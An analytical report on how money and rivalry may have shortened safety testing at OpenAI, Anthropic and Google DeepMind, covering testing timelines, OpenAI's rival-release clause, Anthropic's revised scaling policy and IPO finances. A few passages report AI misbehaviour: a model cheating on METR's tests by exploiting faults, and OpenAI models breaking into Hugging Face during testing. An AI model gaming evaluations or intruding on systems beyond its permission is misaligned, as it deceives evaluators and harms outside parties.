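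- **4 November:** METR received an early checkpoint.
- **7 November:** It received a second one.
- **11 November:** OpenAI told METR to treat the second checkpoint as final.
- **12 November:** OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint, and that METR should ideally run its tests again.
- **14 November:** METR sent OpenAI a preliminary version of its report.

METR therefore had two days between learning of the bug and sharing its first conclusions. It still judged the model to be a low-risk improvement on GPT-5, partly because of assurances from OpenAI that METR could not check. The log also shows that a tester given two weeks of access can have the right model for much less of that time.

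### Gemini 2.5 Pro's late model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, which describes a model's limits and safety tests. According to Fortune (2025), critics said this broke promises Google had made to the US government in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. Google published a six-page card about three weeks later, on 16 April. Fortune reported that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called it "meager".

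Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate". According to Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), its policy was to publish one detailed technical report for each family of models after the family became generally available. Gemini 2.5 Pro was still officially a preview. According to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, Google updated the card on 28 April to mention outside testers but did not name them. The detailed report appeared in late June. In August, Fortune (2025) reported that British lawmakers were accusing the company of a breach of trust.

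A late report doesn't show that testing was short, because Google may have finished its tests before the launch and been slow to write them up. But Google has said it gave the model to the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, only after the release, so the institute could not have influenced the decision to launch.

No document or employee ties the delay to money or to a rival. It may have been habit. Google had last published dangerous-capability test results in June 2024, for a model it had announced that February (Dataconomy, 2025). Critics found Meta's card for Llama 4 similarly short on detail. Like Google, Meta had a profitable business to pay for its models, so a shortage of capital is unlikely to explain either the delay or the lack of detail.

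### The rival-release clause

Within a week of the Financial Times report, OpenAI published a second version of its Preparedness Framework. The framework requires adequate safeguards before release for models with "High" capability in a dangerous field, and during development for those with "Critical" capability. According to The Decoder, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and OpenAI's management decides.

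The new version also covers what happens if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In that case OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, on four conditions set out in OpenAI's announcement:

1. It first confirms rigorously that the risk landscape has changed.
2. It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
3. It judges that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
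4. It still keeps its safeguards at a more protective level.

The reasoning is that safeguards prevent less harm when people can get the same help elsewhere. Suppose a rival releases a model that gives useful advice on making a pathogen, with no filter. OpenAI has a similar model behind a strict filter, which also turns away some honest biologists. Anyone with bad intentions can use the rival's model, so OpenAI's filter now protects the public less, but OpenAI still loses just as many customers. The clause could let OpenAI loosen the filter, as long as its safeguards remained stricter than the rival's.

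This reasoning has weaknesses. A second dangerous model may be cheaper or more capable than the first, or may stay available after a government shuts the first one down. If several developers adopted such clauses, the least careful could lower the standard for the others. OpenAI would also judge for itself whether it had met the conditions. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that critics of the clause included Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for stricter control of AI.

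The clause was still in place in June 2026. OpenAI's announcement included it that month, and METR (2026) assessed GPT-5.6 Sol against a threshold in the second version of the framework. OpenAI has since added a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for Californian and European rules, but says that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. According to the new document, OpenAI will continue to develop the Preparedness Framework, so the clause's wording could change.

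OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause for any release up to GPT-5.2, and it would have to say so publicly if it did. The clause is still useful evidence about motives, because it shows the company planning for the possibility that a rival could affect its safeguards. The trigger is a rival's release, not a shortage of money. The clause also covers only the strength of safeguards and does not permit shorter testing.

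### The code red of December 2025

Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, and it beat OpenAI's best model on several measures. On 1 December Altman declared a code red at OpenAI. He told employees to put off plans for advertisements in ChatGPT and work on improving the models, according to *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*.

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.2 later in December but moved the date forward because of pressure from competitors, according to sources quoted in *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 'code red' response to Google is coming next week*. The company set a date of 9 December and launched the model on the 11th, less than three weeks earlier than originally planned. *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after 'code red' memo* cites a report that some employees had asked for more time to improve the model. They do not seem to have asked for safety reasons, and no account describes a test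 that OpenAI skipped.

Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, denied that the code red had directly produced the model (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). Her denial is compatible with the leaks, because a developer cannot build a new frontier model in ten days but can move the launch of one that is nearly ready. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, also played down the episode, telling Bloomberg that the company had declared code reds before to make staff focus on one goal (*OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says*, 2025).

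The evidence in this case supports rivalry as a motive more than an immediate need for cash. Advertisements would have brought in revenue, but OpenAI delayed them even though it was losing billions of dollars a year. Still, ChatGPT's traffic was reportedly falling, and investors had valued the company on the expectation of rapid growth. Altman may have given up earlier revenue to protect future revenue. A company that depended less on growth might have worried less about losing the lead for a few weeks.

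### How often the lead changes

Epoch AI counted 17 changes of lead among frontier models from February 2024 to June 2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks. A developer that tested a model for six months, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, could expect the lead to change three times before release. GPT-5.2 came out about three and a half weeks after Gemini 3, which is half the median.

The figures show intense rivalry, but not that it shortened testing. A new leader may be only slightly better than the last, and customers may not notice. Developers also had large sums at stake throughout that period, so counting changes in the lead cannot separate the effect of rivalry from that of the need for capital.

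Nobody seems to have published a systematic study of testing periods across developers. The best-documented figures are all for OpenAI's models, and they measure different things.

| Model | Date | Reported time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Six months | Safety testing before release |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | One week | OpenAI's own preparedness tests |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | One week | METR's access before release |
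| o3 | April 2025 | Days | Time for staff and outside testers |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | Two weeks | METR's evaluation |

Testing time fell most between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. OpenAI had not yet signed most of the compute contracts that now put pressure on it, so those contracts cannot have caused the drop, though they may have helped keep testing short afterwards. The later figures show no clear trend, and each covers only part of the work on a model.

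Testers were still complaining about time in 2026. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some said they had days for testing where they used to have weeks. Several groups often had to share one connection to a model, with capped usage, and bigger tests were becoming too expensive because they needed so much compute. The need for capital can therefore affect safety work regardless of launch dates, since testers use the same scarce chips as researchers and customers.

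*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) provides more systematic evidence on when developers publish evaluations of matters such as fairness and environmental costs. Of the 1,493 results it found in developers' reports, 87 per cent appeared when the model was released and 13 per cent later. The later reports tended to be more thorough, but some took a long time, such as the fairness results for GPT-3.5, which appeared a year and a half after its release. The data exclude tests that developers ran but kept private, and do not show how long any test took.

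### Gaps in the record

Some of the drop in testing time may be harmless. Developers now often update a model without retraining it from scratch, and The Decoder reports that OpenAI wants automated tests that can keep up with frequent updates. These reasons justify shorter testing better for an update than for a model with new abilities, such as o3. Automated tests are also best at finding dangers that someone has already thought of, and nobody may have anticipated the dangers that testers found two months into their work on GPT-4.

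Most accounts of rushed work come from people who disapproved of it. Employees who think the testing was adequate have little reason to contact a newspaper. Many of the critics spoke anonymously, so readers cannot judge how much they saw. The account of GPT-4o is the most reliable of those about OpenAI because a company representative agreed that testing took a single week and was done under pressure.

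Testers who publish under their own names face other limits. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on confidential information. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a compilation miclchen made largely with an AI model, found that for many models, developers had never disclosed how long outsiders tested them.

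More time would not have solved every problem. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated by exploiting faults in the tests. METR tried to estimate the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model could complete half the time. It got about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 if it counted as success, and considered neither figure reliable. Counting days of testing also leaves out the quality of METR's access, which was unusually good. METR had the model's raw reasoning and a version without the normal safeguards, and it learned about incidents inside OpenAI.

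Testing before release also does not address the dangers a model poses while only its developer has it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that in this period staff may misuse the model, thieves may steal it, or it may act against its developer's wishes. In July 2026, during safety testing, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A long delay before release protects customers, but it does little to reduce these dangers if the developer uses the model internally in the meantime.

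Finally, outsiders rarely hear about launches that developers quietly postpone. The two delays that Zico Kolter's safety committee requested became public only because Musk sued OpenAI. Journalists learn of rushed launches from the people who had to rush, but nobody has a reason to complain when a launch slips by a month before it has been announced.

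## Anthropic: from a pledge to pause to a stock market listing

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 to develop AI with more attention to safety. One of them, Dario Amodei, had written most of OpenAI's Charter, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop building more capable models whenever its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 it made that promise depend on its lead over competitors, and in November it sold shares to the public.

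### A place at the frontier

The founders argued that a developer needs to be at the frontier to influence how safely the world builds AI. The worst dangers may appear only in the most capable models, so safety researchers need such models to study. Governments and rival companies also listen more to a developer with a leading product than to a critic without one. If somebody is going to build very powerful AI anyway, the founders wanted careful people to be among the first. In the prospectus, Anthropic makes a similar case to investors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* quotes Anthropic's description of a culture in which "frontier AI capability and safety are mutually reinforcing".

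Critics answer that Anthropic added another well-funded competitor to a race it considers dangerous, and some of the evidence supports them. Anthropic competed with OpenAI for investors' money, which added to the pressure on OpenAI to change its structure. In September 2026, Amodei called for a slower pace. Later that month, Anthropic released its Claude Opus 5.5 model to counter the momentum of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026).

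There is also some evidence that Anthropic influenced other developers. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework three months after Anthropic published a similar policy, although OpenAI might have done so anyway. The disagreement depends on how fast the other developers would have moved without Anthropic, which nobody can observe.

The founders' argument also affects how Anthropic thinks about money. If its influence depends on being at the frontier, then its mission requires the money to stay there, and a pause that made it fall behind would undermine that mission. TIME reported in 2024 that Anthropic had raised $7 billion in a year, mostly from Amazon and Google, and would need more. By the end of September 2026 it had raised a total of $141.1 billion, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026).

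### The pledge of 2023 and its replacement

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the levels biologists use for handling dangerous germs. Each level set procedures to prevent theft and misuse of a model. Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever it became able to build larger models before it could follow the procedures for their level. It allowed an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state racing recklessly towards a catastrophe. It also promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could support a pause.

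Anthropic's 2023 policy would have required the company to stop if its testers found that a new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon and the company's security was too weak to keep thieves from copying the model. Anthropic would have had to fix its security before continuing, even if a rival was about to release something similar.

Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed Anthropic's commitment to pause in cases where the company lacks a significant lead over its competitors. It relies more on disclosure, through roadmaps of planned safety work and regular reports on risk.

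Anthropic's reason follows from its founding argument. If a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses the models it needs for safety research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz finds the same reasoning in the prospectus. Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but it considers Amodei's other pacing proposals useful only if the whole industry takes part.

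One objection is that the new condition removes the pledge when a rival is close behind. A pledge to pause matters most then, because the company is most tempted to carry on. The condition may also rarely be met, since leads at the frontier typically last only weeks. If a significant lead means several months, almost no developer has one. Anthropic also judges its own position and can hardly be neutral.

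Investors may have wanted the change, but there is no public evidence that they asked for it. The change came before most of the big contracts. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, excluding equipment leases, grew from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion by the end of June 2026. Suppliers and shareholders would have had more to fear from the old pledge, under which Anthropic might have stopped training while its competitors continued. But Anthropic also had enough cash in mid-2026 to keep the promise about its finances. A shortage of money therefore does not explain the new policy on its own, and fear of falling behind explains it at least as well.

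### Revenue, compute and operating losses

Anthropic filed a confidential draft with the SEC in June 2026, a public prospectus on 26 October and amendments on 2 and 10 November. The table combines figures from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026), The Korea Times, Tom's Hardware and CNN Chile. The 2024 compute figure is approximate because it is derived from the statement that compute costs tripled in 2025. The third-quarter compute figure is the nine-month total minus the first-half total.

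| Billions of dollars | Revenue | Operating loss | Compute and infrastructure | Compute as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.04 | 0.55 | Far above revenue | Over 100% |
| 2024 | 0.39 | 2.98 | About 2.4 | Over 600% |
| 2025 | 4.59 | 8.06 | 7.33 | 160% |
| First half of 2025 | 1.16 | 2.14 | 2.33 | 201% |
| First half of 2026 | 16.29 | 0.69 | 8.95 | 55% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 16.96 | 0.57 | 9.86 | 58% |

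The operating loss for 2025 includes $1.5 billion that Anthropic paid to settle Bartz, a copyright case brought by authors. Without the settlement, the company would still have lost more than $6 billion on revenue of less than $5 billion.

Anthropic's revenue grew fourteenfold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while its compute costs grew less than fourfold, so compute fell from 201 to 55 per cent of revenue. Anthropic buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so when it gained more customers than it expected, it earned far more from chips it had already ordered. It made its first operating profit, of $974 million, in the second quarter of 2026.

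In the third quarter, Anthropic needed more capacity than it had ordered and spent $5 billion on expensive short-term compute. It also recorded a $2 billion non-cash charge for its charitable donation programme, without which it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. That charge is a cost of Anthropic's public purpose, but it is for charity and is unrelated to delaying a model.

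Tom's Hardware estimates that in the first half of 2026 at least $5.9 billion of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude, rather than on serving customers. After the costs of serving customers, partner fees and marketing, Anthropic had about 66% of its revenue left, or nearly $11 billion over the six months. It could have made a large profit by selling its existing models and doing less research. Anthropic needed so much money because it was building the next models, and a developer with weaker rivals could have built them more slowly.

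### Why the net loss was $80.7 billion

Amazon, Google and other backers had put billions of dollars into Anthropic through convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. Until the notes convert, Anthropic counts them as debt, valued at what the shares would be worth. Muppidi and Hirsch (2026) explain in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* that as the company's valuation soared, the value of this debt rose too, and accounting rules treated the increase as a loss.

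Suppose an investor lends $1 billion to a company worth $100 billion, in return for notes that will convert into 1 per cent of its shares. If the company's value rises to $300 billion, the notes are worth $3 billion. The company records the $2 billion increase as a loss, although it has paid out no cash and its business has done well.

Charges of this kind made up about 90 per cent of the net loss for the first half of 2026. They continued in the third quarter and reached $94.3 billion for the first nine months of the year. CNN Chile also reports $10.4 billion of other expenses for the same period, mostly from the way Anthropic accounts for financing agreements with its partners.

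The revaluation has a cost for existing shareholders, because the noteholders will receive valuable shares for a small outlay, but it doesn't require Anthropic to pay out cash. Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that the company's operations brought in more cash than they used in the first half, and that it spent only $482 million on capital expenditure. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held about $131 billion of it. Most of the expense is still to come, under contracts for computing capacity that suppliers have yet to deliver.

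### Contracts with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX

The amounts and exit terms below are from Tom's Hardware's reading of the October prospectus.

| Supplier | Amount | Term | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaks the contract and does not put it right |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google does the same |
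| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Only for a serious breach, or for capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027 |

The Google contract has the same shortfall clause as the Amazon one. SpaceX will be the most expensive of the four suppliers in any one year. At full delivery, which Anthropic expects in December 2026, its contract costs about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year. The minimums for the other three together average about $33 billion a year. Anthropic can cancel the SpaceX contract on three months' notice, at a cost of roughly $9 billion, and so escape more than half of the combined annual cost. But SpaceX has the same right to cancel and owns a rival developer, so Anthropic can't rely on keeping that capacity.

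Broadcom is leasing Anthropic equipment built around Google's chips for about $161.2 billion, and neither company can cancel unless the other defaults. Anthropic's contracts with two data-centre companies, Nscale and Lambda, are worth up to $44.6 billion and about $41.3 billion respectively. Either side can end $34.9 billion of the Lambda deal if Lambda does not secure a site in time. An agreement for AMD's chips should exceed $20 billion but does not fix an amount.

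Some of Anthropic's suppliers also invest in it, sell its models and compete with it. Amazon has invested $13 billion since 2023 and may invest another $20 billion, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. The article also reports that 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. In the draft prospectus, Anthropic warned that these companies also develop competing models, so their interests "may not be fully aligned" with its own. If Anthropic held back a model, its suppliers would lose sales through their cloud services, although they would still receive the minimum payments.

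### Why the published totals differ

Press reports have put Anthropic's commitments at anywhere from $417 billion to more than $900 billion. The contracts grew during 2026, and journalists counted different ones.

| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $417 billion | Signed agreements with compute providers, without the capacity Anthropic has reserved for 2028 to 2031 |
| $441 billion | The 70 per cent of seven contracts, worth $630 billion in all, that Anthropic cannot cancel |
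| $518 billion | Contracts with six partners in the June draft, including some that Anthropic can cancel |
| $782 billion to $807 billion | All the deals named in the October prospectus, including maximum amounts and estimates |
| $895.4 billion | Anthropic's own total of purchase commitments and leases in the amendment of 2 November |
| $900.9 billion | The same total in a later amendment |

Some reports round the $518 billion to "more than $500 billion". According to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* (2026), the June draft listed $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31.4 billion for Microsoft, $161.2 billion for Broadcom, up to $84.5 billion for SpaceX's subsidiary xAI, and about $20 billion for AMD, for a total of $518.2 billion. The first four amounts, which Anthropic largely cannot get out of, come to $413.7 billion, or 80 per cent of the total.

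That subtotal is close to the $417 billion that UA.News reported, citing Fortune, so the two figures probably cover much the same contracts. UA.News dates its total to the end of 2025, but that seems inconsistent with the $55 billion of minimum purchases Anthropic had then and with Google and Amazon contracts that began in the spring of 2026. Adding the reserved capacity, which Anthropic expects to cost $125 billion to $150 billion, to the $417 billion gives the $542 billion to $567 billion that UA.News also reports.

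By October, Anthropic had enlarged its contracts with Google, Microsoft and SpaceX by a combined $53 billion or so, and the prospectus also described the deals with Nscale and Lambda. The seven contracts behind Tully's $441 billion appear to be those with Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX, Broadcom, Nscale and Lambda. In Tom's Hardware's list, these seven total $637 billion. Adding AMD and the reserved capacity raises the total to between $782 billion and $807 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) warns against treating the higher number as a fixed debt, because it mixes firm commitments with possible spending.

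The October prospectus left Anthropic's own total blank, but the amendment of 2 November gave it as $895.4 billion. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) notes that this figure excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in possible payments under agreements with no fixed amount.

The payment dates affect the pressure to release a model more than the total does. The Korea Times reported that Anthropic planned to spend the $518 billion "in coming year", but CNA reported that the same draft spread the spending over a decade. According to the November amendment, only $69.8 billion was due in the twelve months after September 2026, and about half of the $895.4 billion was due by the end of 2030.

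### Fixed bills and customers who can leave

Anthropic's payments for compute are largely fixed, but most of its revenue depends on usage, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss* (2026) notes. Many of its largest customers have no long-term contract, and Muppidi and Hirsch report that five customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the nine months to September.

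By the end of October, Anthropic's run rate was about $81 billion. It calculates this by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adding twelve months of subscriptions, so a fall in usage shows up within weeks. If revenue stayed at $81 billion for a year, the $69.8 billion of payments due would take 86 per cent of it, before salaries, partner fees or any extra short-term compute. To keep compute at 55 per cent of revenue, Anthropic would need revenue of about $127 billion, 57 per cent more than its October run rate. This is only roughly the growth needed to support the contracts, because payments do not exactly match accounting costs.

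Anthropic has grown faster than that before, but its quarterly revenue growth slowed to 47 per cent in the third quarter, after revenue more than doubled between the first and second. Mowshowitz attributes part of the slowdown to customers' dislike of several recent Claude models and to the quality of OpenAI's Astra. Anthropic's run rate then grew by about $10 billion in October, the month after it released Opus 5.5. One month is not much evidence, and companies may have been busier after the summer, but the figures are consistent with customers moving quickly to the best model. A long delay could therefore reduce Anthropic's revenue while its compute bill stayed the same, as it would for OpenAI.

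### Who can order a delay

Anthropic's managers can decide to postpone a release, and its directors can tell them to. The directors must balance profit against the public benefit, which allows a delay but does not require one. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic warned investors that its public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even at a near-term cost to shareholders.

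The Long-Term Benefit Trust is the main outside check on the directors. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, and the company looks for people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The trust holds a special class of share, Class T, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. Unlike the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, it cannot stop a particular release. It also cannot dismiss the chief executive, as a spokesperson confirmed to TheWrap for *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* in 2023. If the trustees wanted a delay that management opposed, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them, and the new directors would then have to overrule or replace the chief executive. The release could happen before that process was complete.

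Anthropic announced the trust's board majority in April 2026, when the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, according to a forum post by Ewan Kingston, who teaches business ethics. Kingston answers "Kinda" to the question of whether the trust really elects a majority. Narasimhan also sits on the board's safety and risk committee with Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks sound for corporate governance but lacks the character of an AI safety body.

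The seven co-founders have more immediate power. Through a company called Founder LLC, they hold a single Class F share that carries 50.1 per cent of shareholder votes. This lets them elect the directors whom the trust does not choose. Each founder has one vote on how to use the share, so four of them can decide an ordinary question. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports that a founder keeps this vote until he or she has sold or given away 98 per cent of the shares held at the listing. The founders have made non-binding pledges to give away 80 per cent of their holdings.

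This separation of votes from wealth could make a delay easier, because a founder who has given away most of a fortune loses less when the share price falls. But at the listing price of $83, each founder's stake of roughly 240 million shares was worth about $20 billion, so for now all seven would lose heavily if the price fell, as would the charities they hope to fund. Anthropic has also given just under 5 per cent of its shares to a subsidiary that works for the public benefit, and the board can add up to 2 per cent each time the share price rises by another 50 per cent. Like the OpenAI Foundation's warrant, this gives an organisation with a charitable purpose a financial interest in rapid growth.

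According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust by voting. Employees other than the founders will hold Class E shares, which Anthropic says in its registration statement will carry votes only on certain limited matters. OpenAI's employees defeated its board in 2023 by threatening to leave. After that crisis, Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told worried investors and customers that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. But Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that she could see it happening.

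Public shareholders will have little direct say. Financial Express reports that they will have at most 49.9 per cent of the votes on general matters, and they can't choose the directors whom the trust elects. They can still sell their shares, which could lower the price. A lower price would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and reduce the value of the shares it uses to pay staff.

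*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay written before the prospectus became public, argues that nobody can now hold back Anthropic's next training run. It considers the company's own scaling policy, its customers, its compute partners, its future public shareholders and the trust as possible checks, and rejects each. The claim is too strong, because management can stop training and did pause some of it in the summer of 2026. It is more convincing if it means that nobody can force management to stop. Anthropic's structure protects leaders who want to delay a model from shareholders who object, but it gives outsiders no quick way to force a delay.

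### The November listing

In September, investors expected the listing to value Anthropic at more than $2 trillion. By 10 November the company was offering 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which would value it at up to about $1.4 trillion, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica. Nadchodzi gigantyczny debiut na giełdzie*. Seven chip and cloud companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom, agreed to buy another $26 billion of non-voting shares at the public offering price.

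Demand was stronger than the price range had implied. Anthropic's listing raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, a little less than the record $85.7 billion SpaceX raised five months earlier. The price values the company at about $1.5 trillion.

On 9 November, the day before it filed the price range, Anthropic announced two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Rzeczpospolita calls them the company's first frontier models since Amodei's appeal for a slower pace, which is true only if Opus 5.5 does not count as one. Pressure from investors could explain the timing, but so could competition from OpenAI, which had launched Astra two months earlier. Anthropic needed to win back customers whether or not it was going public. It said both models had passed rigorous safety tests, and that it had built new tools to evaluate them before release and monitor them afterwards. There is no public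 evidence that it shortened the tests to meet the date.

Around the time of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would not bend to business pressure. He and the other founders have the votes to keep that promise if they agree among themselves, an advantage few chief executives of listed companies have. But the promise leaves out what Anthropic would give up, and Mowshowitz was doubtful after reading the prospectus. In his reading, Anthropic wants credit for a grand mission while sounding like an ordinary company, and plays down both the danger of its technology and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also finds in it the claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI, the kind of progress that critics most want developers to slow.

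The prospectus does contain contrary warnings, including one quoted by The Straits Times that Anthropic's structure may lead to decisions that "conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests". The warning protects the company if shareholders later complain about a delay, but does not commit it to any action. Mowshowitz's inference also has limits, because a company selling shares has good reason to sound ordinary even if its leaders would accept large losses in an emergency.

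The listing made a delay easier to afford. Anthropic held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. If most of the $81.3 billion raised went to the company rather than to selling shareholders, it could pay its compute commitments for about three years at the first year's rate, even with no revenue. The more likely obstacles to a delay are the growth that investors expected when they paid $83 a share and the founders' belief that Anthropic can do little for safety if it falls behind.

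## Google DeepMind, DeepSeek and Safe Superintelligence: three other ways to pay

OpenAI and Anthropic both depend on outside investors and owe large sums to cloud companies under long contracts. Google DeepMind is funded mainly by the profits of its parent company, Alphabet. The Chinese developer DeepSeek started with money from its founder's hedge fund, and Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has spent investors' money for two years without selling anything. If fundraising and fixed bills make developers hurry, these three should have been slower to release models.

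### DeepMind's sale and its bid for autonomy

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014. Reports at the time put the price at $650 million, according to ETV Bharat's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026), while Analytics India Magazine's *Google Turns Down DeepMind’s Autonomy Bid* gives $600 million. DeepMind had no income at first, so Google paid for its research. In 2019 DeepMind lost £477 million, and its parent wrote off about £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debts, according to the company's accounts.

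DeepMind's founders wanted some say over how Google used their work, and Google agreed to set up an ethics and safety board when it bought the company. Suleyman had pushed for the board harder than DeepMind's other leaders had, according to a review of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's book about Hassabis. Google never announced its members.

DeepMind's managers later sought a separate legal structure and negotiated with Google for two years, until Google ended the talks in April 2021. Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the managers had proposed a partial spin-out or a legal form that nonprofit groups use. Instead, an ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

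The managers had little to bargain with because Google owned DeepMind, paid its bills and supplied its chips. DeepMind's founders had already sold control of their company by 2019, when OpenAI's nonprofit took Microsoft's money but kept legal control of its own. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, and made the combined unit responsible for its Gemini models.

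### Alphabet starts raising outside money

Alphabet still earns most of its revenue from advertising, which brought in $82 billion of its $127.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Its capital expenditure was $52.5 billion in 2024, according to CNA's *Alphabet hikes capex again after earnings beat on strong ad, cloud demand*. IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* reports that Alphabet expects to spend $195 billion to $205 billion in 2026 and significantly more in 2027.

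Alphabet's operations no longer bring in enough cash to cover its capital expenditure. The difference between the two, its free cash flow, turned negative for the first time in the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter, operations brought in $42.3 billion and capital expenditure was $51.4 billion, a gap of $9.1 billion. A $5.2 billion payment for an old European fine accounted for more than half of that gap.

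The table shows the outside funding Alphabet raised in the first nine months of 2026. The figures come from Asianet Newsable's *Google-Parent Alphabet Reportedly Targets Up To $25B Debt Offering*, iDNES.cz's *Alphabet ve druhém čtvrtletí téměř zečtyřnásobil zisk, tržby překonaly odhady* and IBTimes UK.

| 2026 | What Alphabet sold | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| February | Bonds, including one that runs for 100 years | 20.0 |
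| Second quarter | New shares | 49.6 |
| Second quarter | Notes | 20.3 |
| Third quarter | Notes | 28.7 |
| Third quarter | New shares, sold gradually on the market | 12.4 |

The total is $131 billion. In August, Asianet Newsable put the year's fundraising at more than $125 billion, but that figure included all of the nearly $85 billion of shares Alphabet planned to sell, some of them to Berkshire Hathaway, and left out the second-quarter notes. By the end of September, Alphabet had received about $62 billion from share sales.

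Alphabet did not need most of this money immediately. It raised $41.1 billion in the third quarter to cover a gap of $9.1 billion, and ended the quarter with $265.1 billion in cash and marketable securities, enough to cover the same gap every quarter for seven years. Analysts expect free cash flow to stay negative until the quarter ending in September 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours*. In NDTV Profit's *Google Parent Alphabet Hikes Spending Outlook*, the analyst Thomas Monteiro doubts that the company can keep paying for everything out of its own cash flow.

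DeepMind uses only part of the data centres Alphabet builds, which also run Google's search engine and serve cloud customers. By June, those customers had signed contracts for $514 billion of future work. One of them is Anthropic, so Google, like SpaceX, makes money when a rival developer grows.

### Did a rich parent make DeepMind patient?

In a Time interview from the weeks after ChatGPT's launch, *DeepMind’s CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He’s Urging Caution*, Hassabis advised against moving fast and breaking things. Within months he told Mallaby that "this is wartime" and that OpenAI and Microsoft had "parked the tanks on the lawn".

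ChatGPT's success had changed the situation, though DeepMind's money still came from the same source. The chatbot was answering questions that people used to type into Google, and advertising on those searches pays for DeepMind. A profitable parent company can afford to let its researchers take their time, but it has a reason to hurry them once a rival's AI threatens the business that makes the profits.

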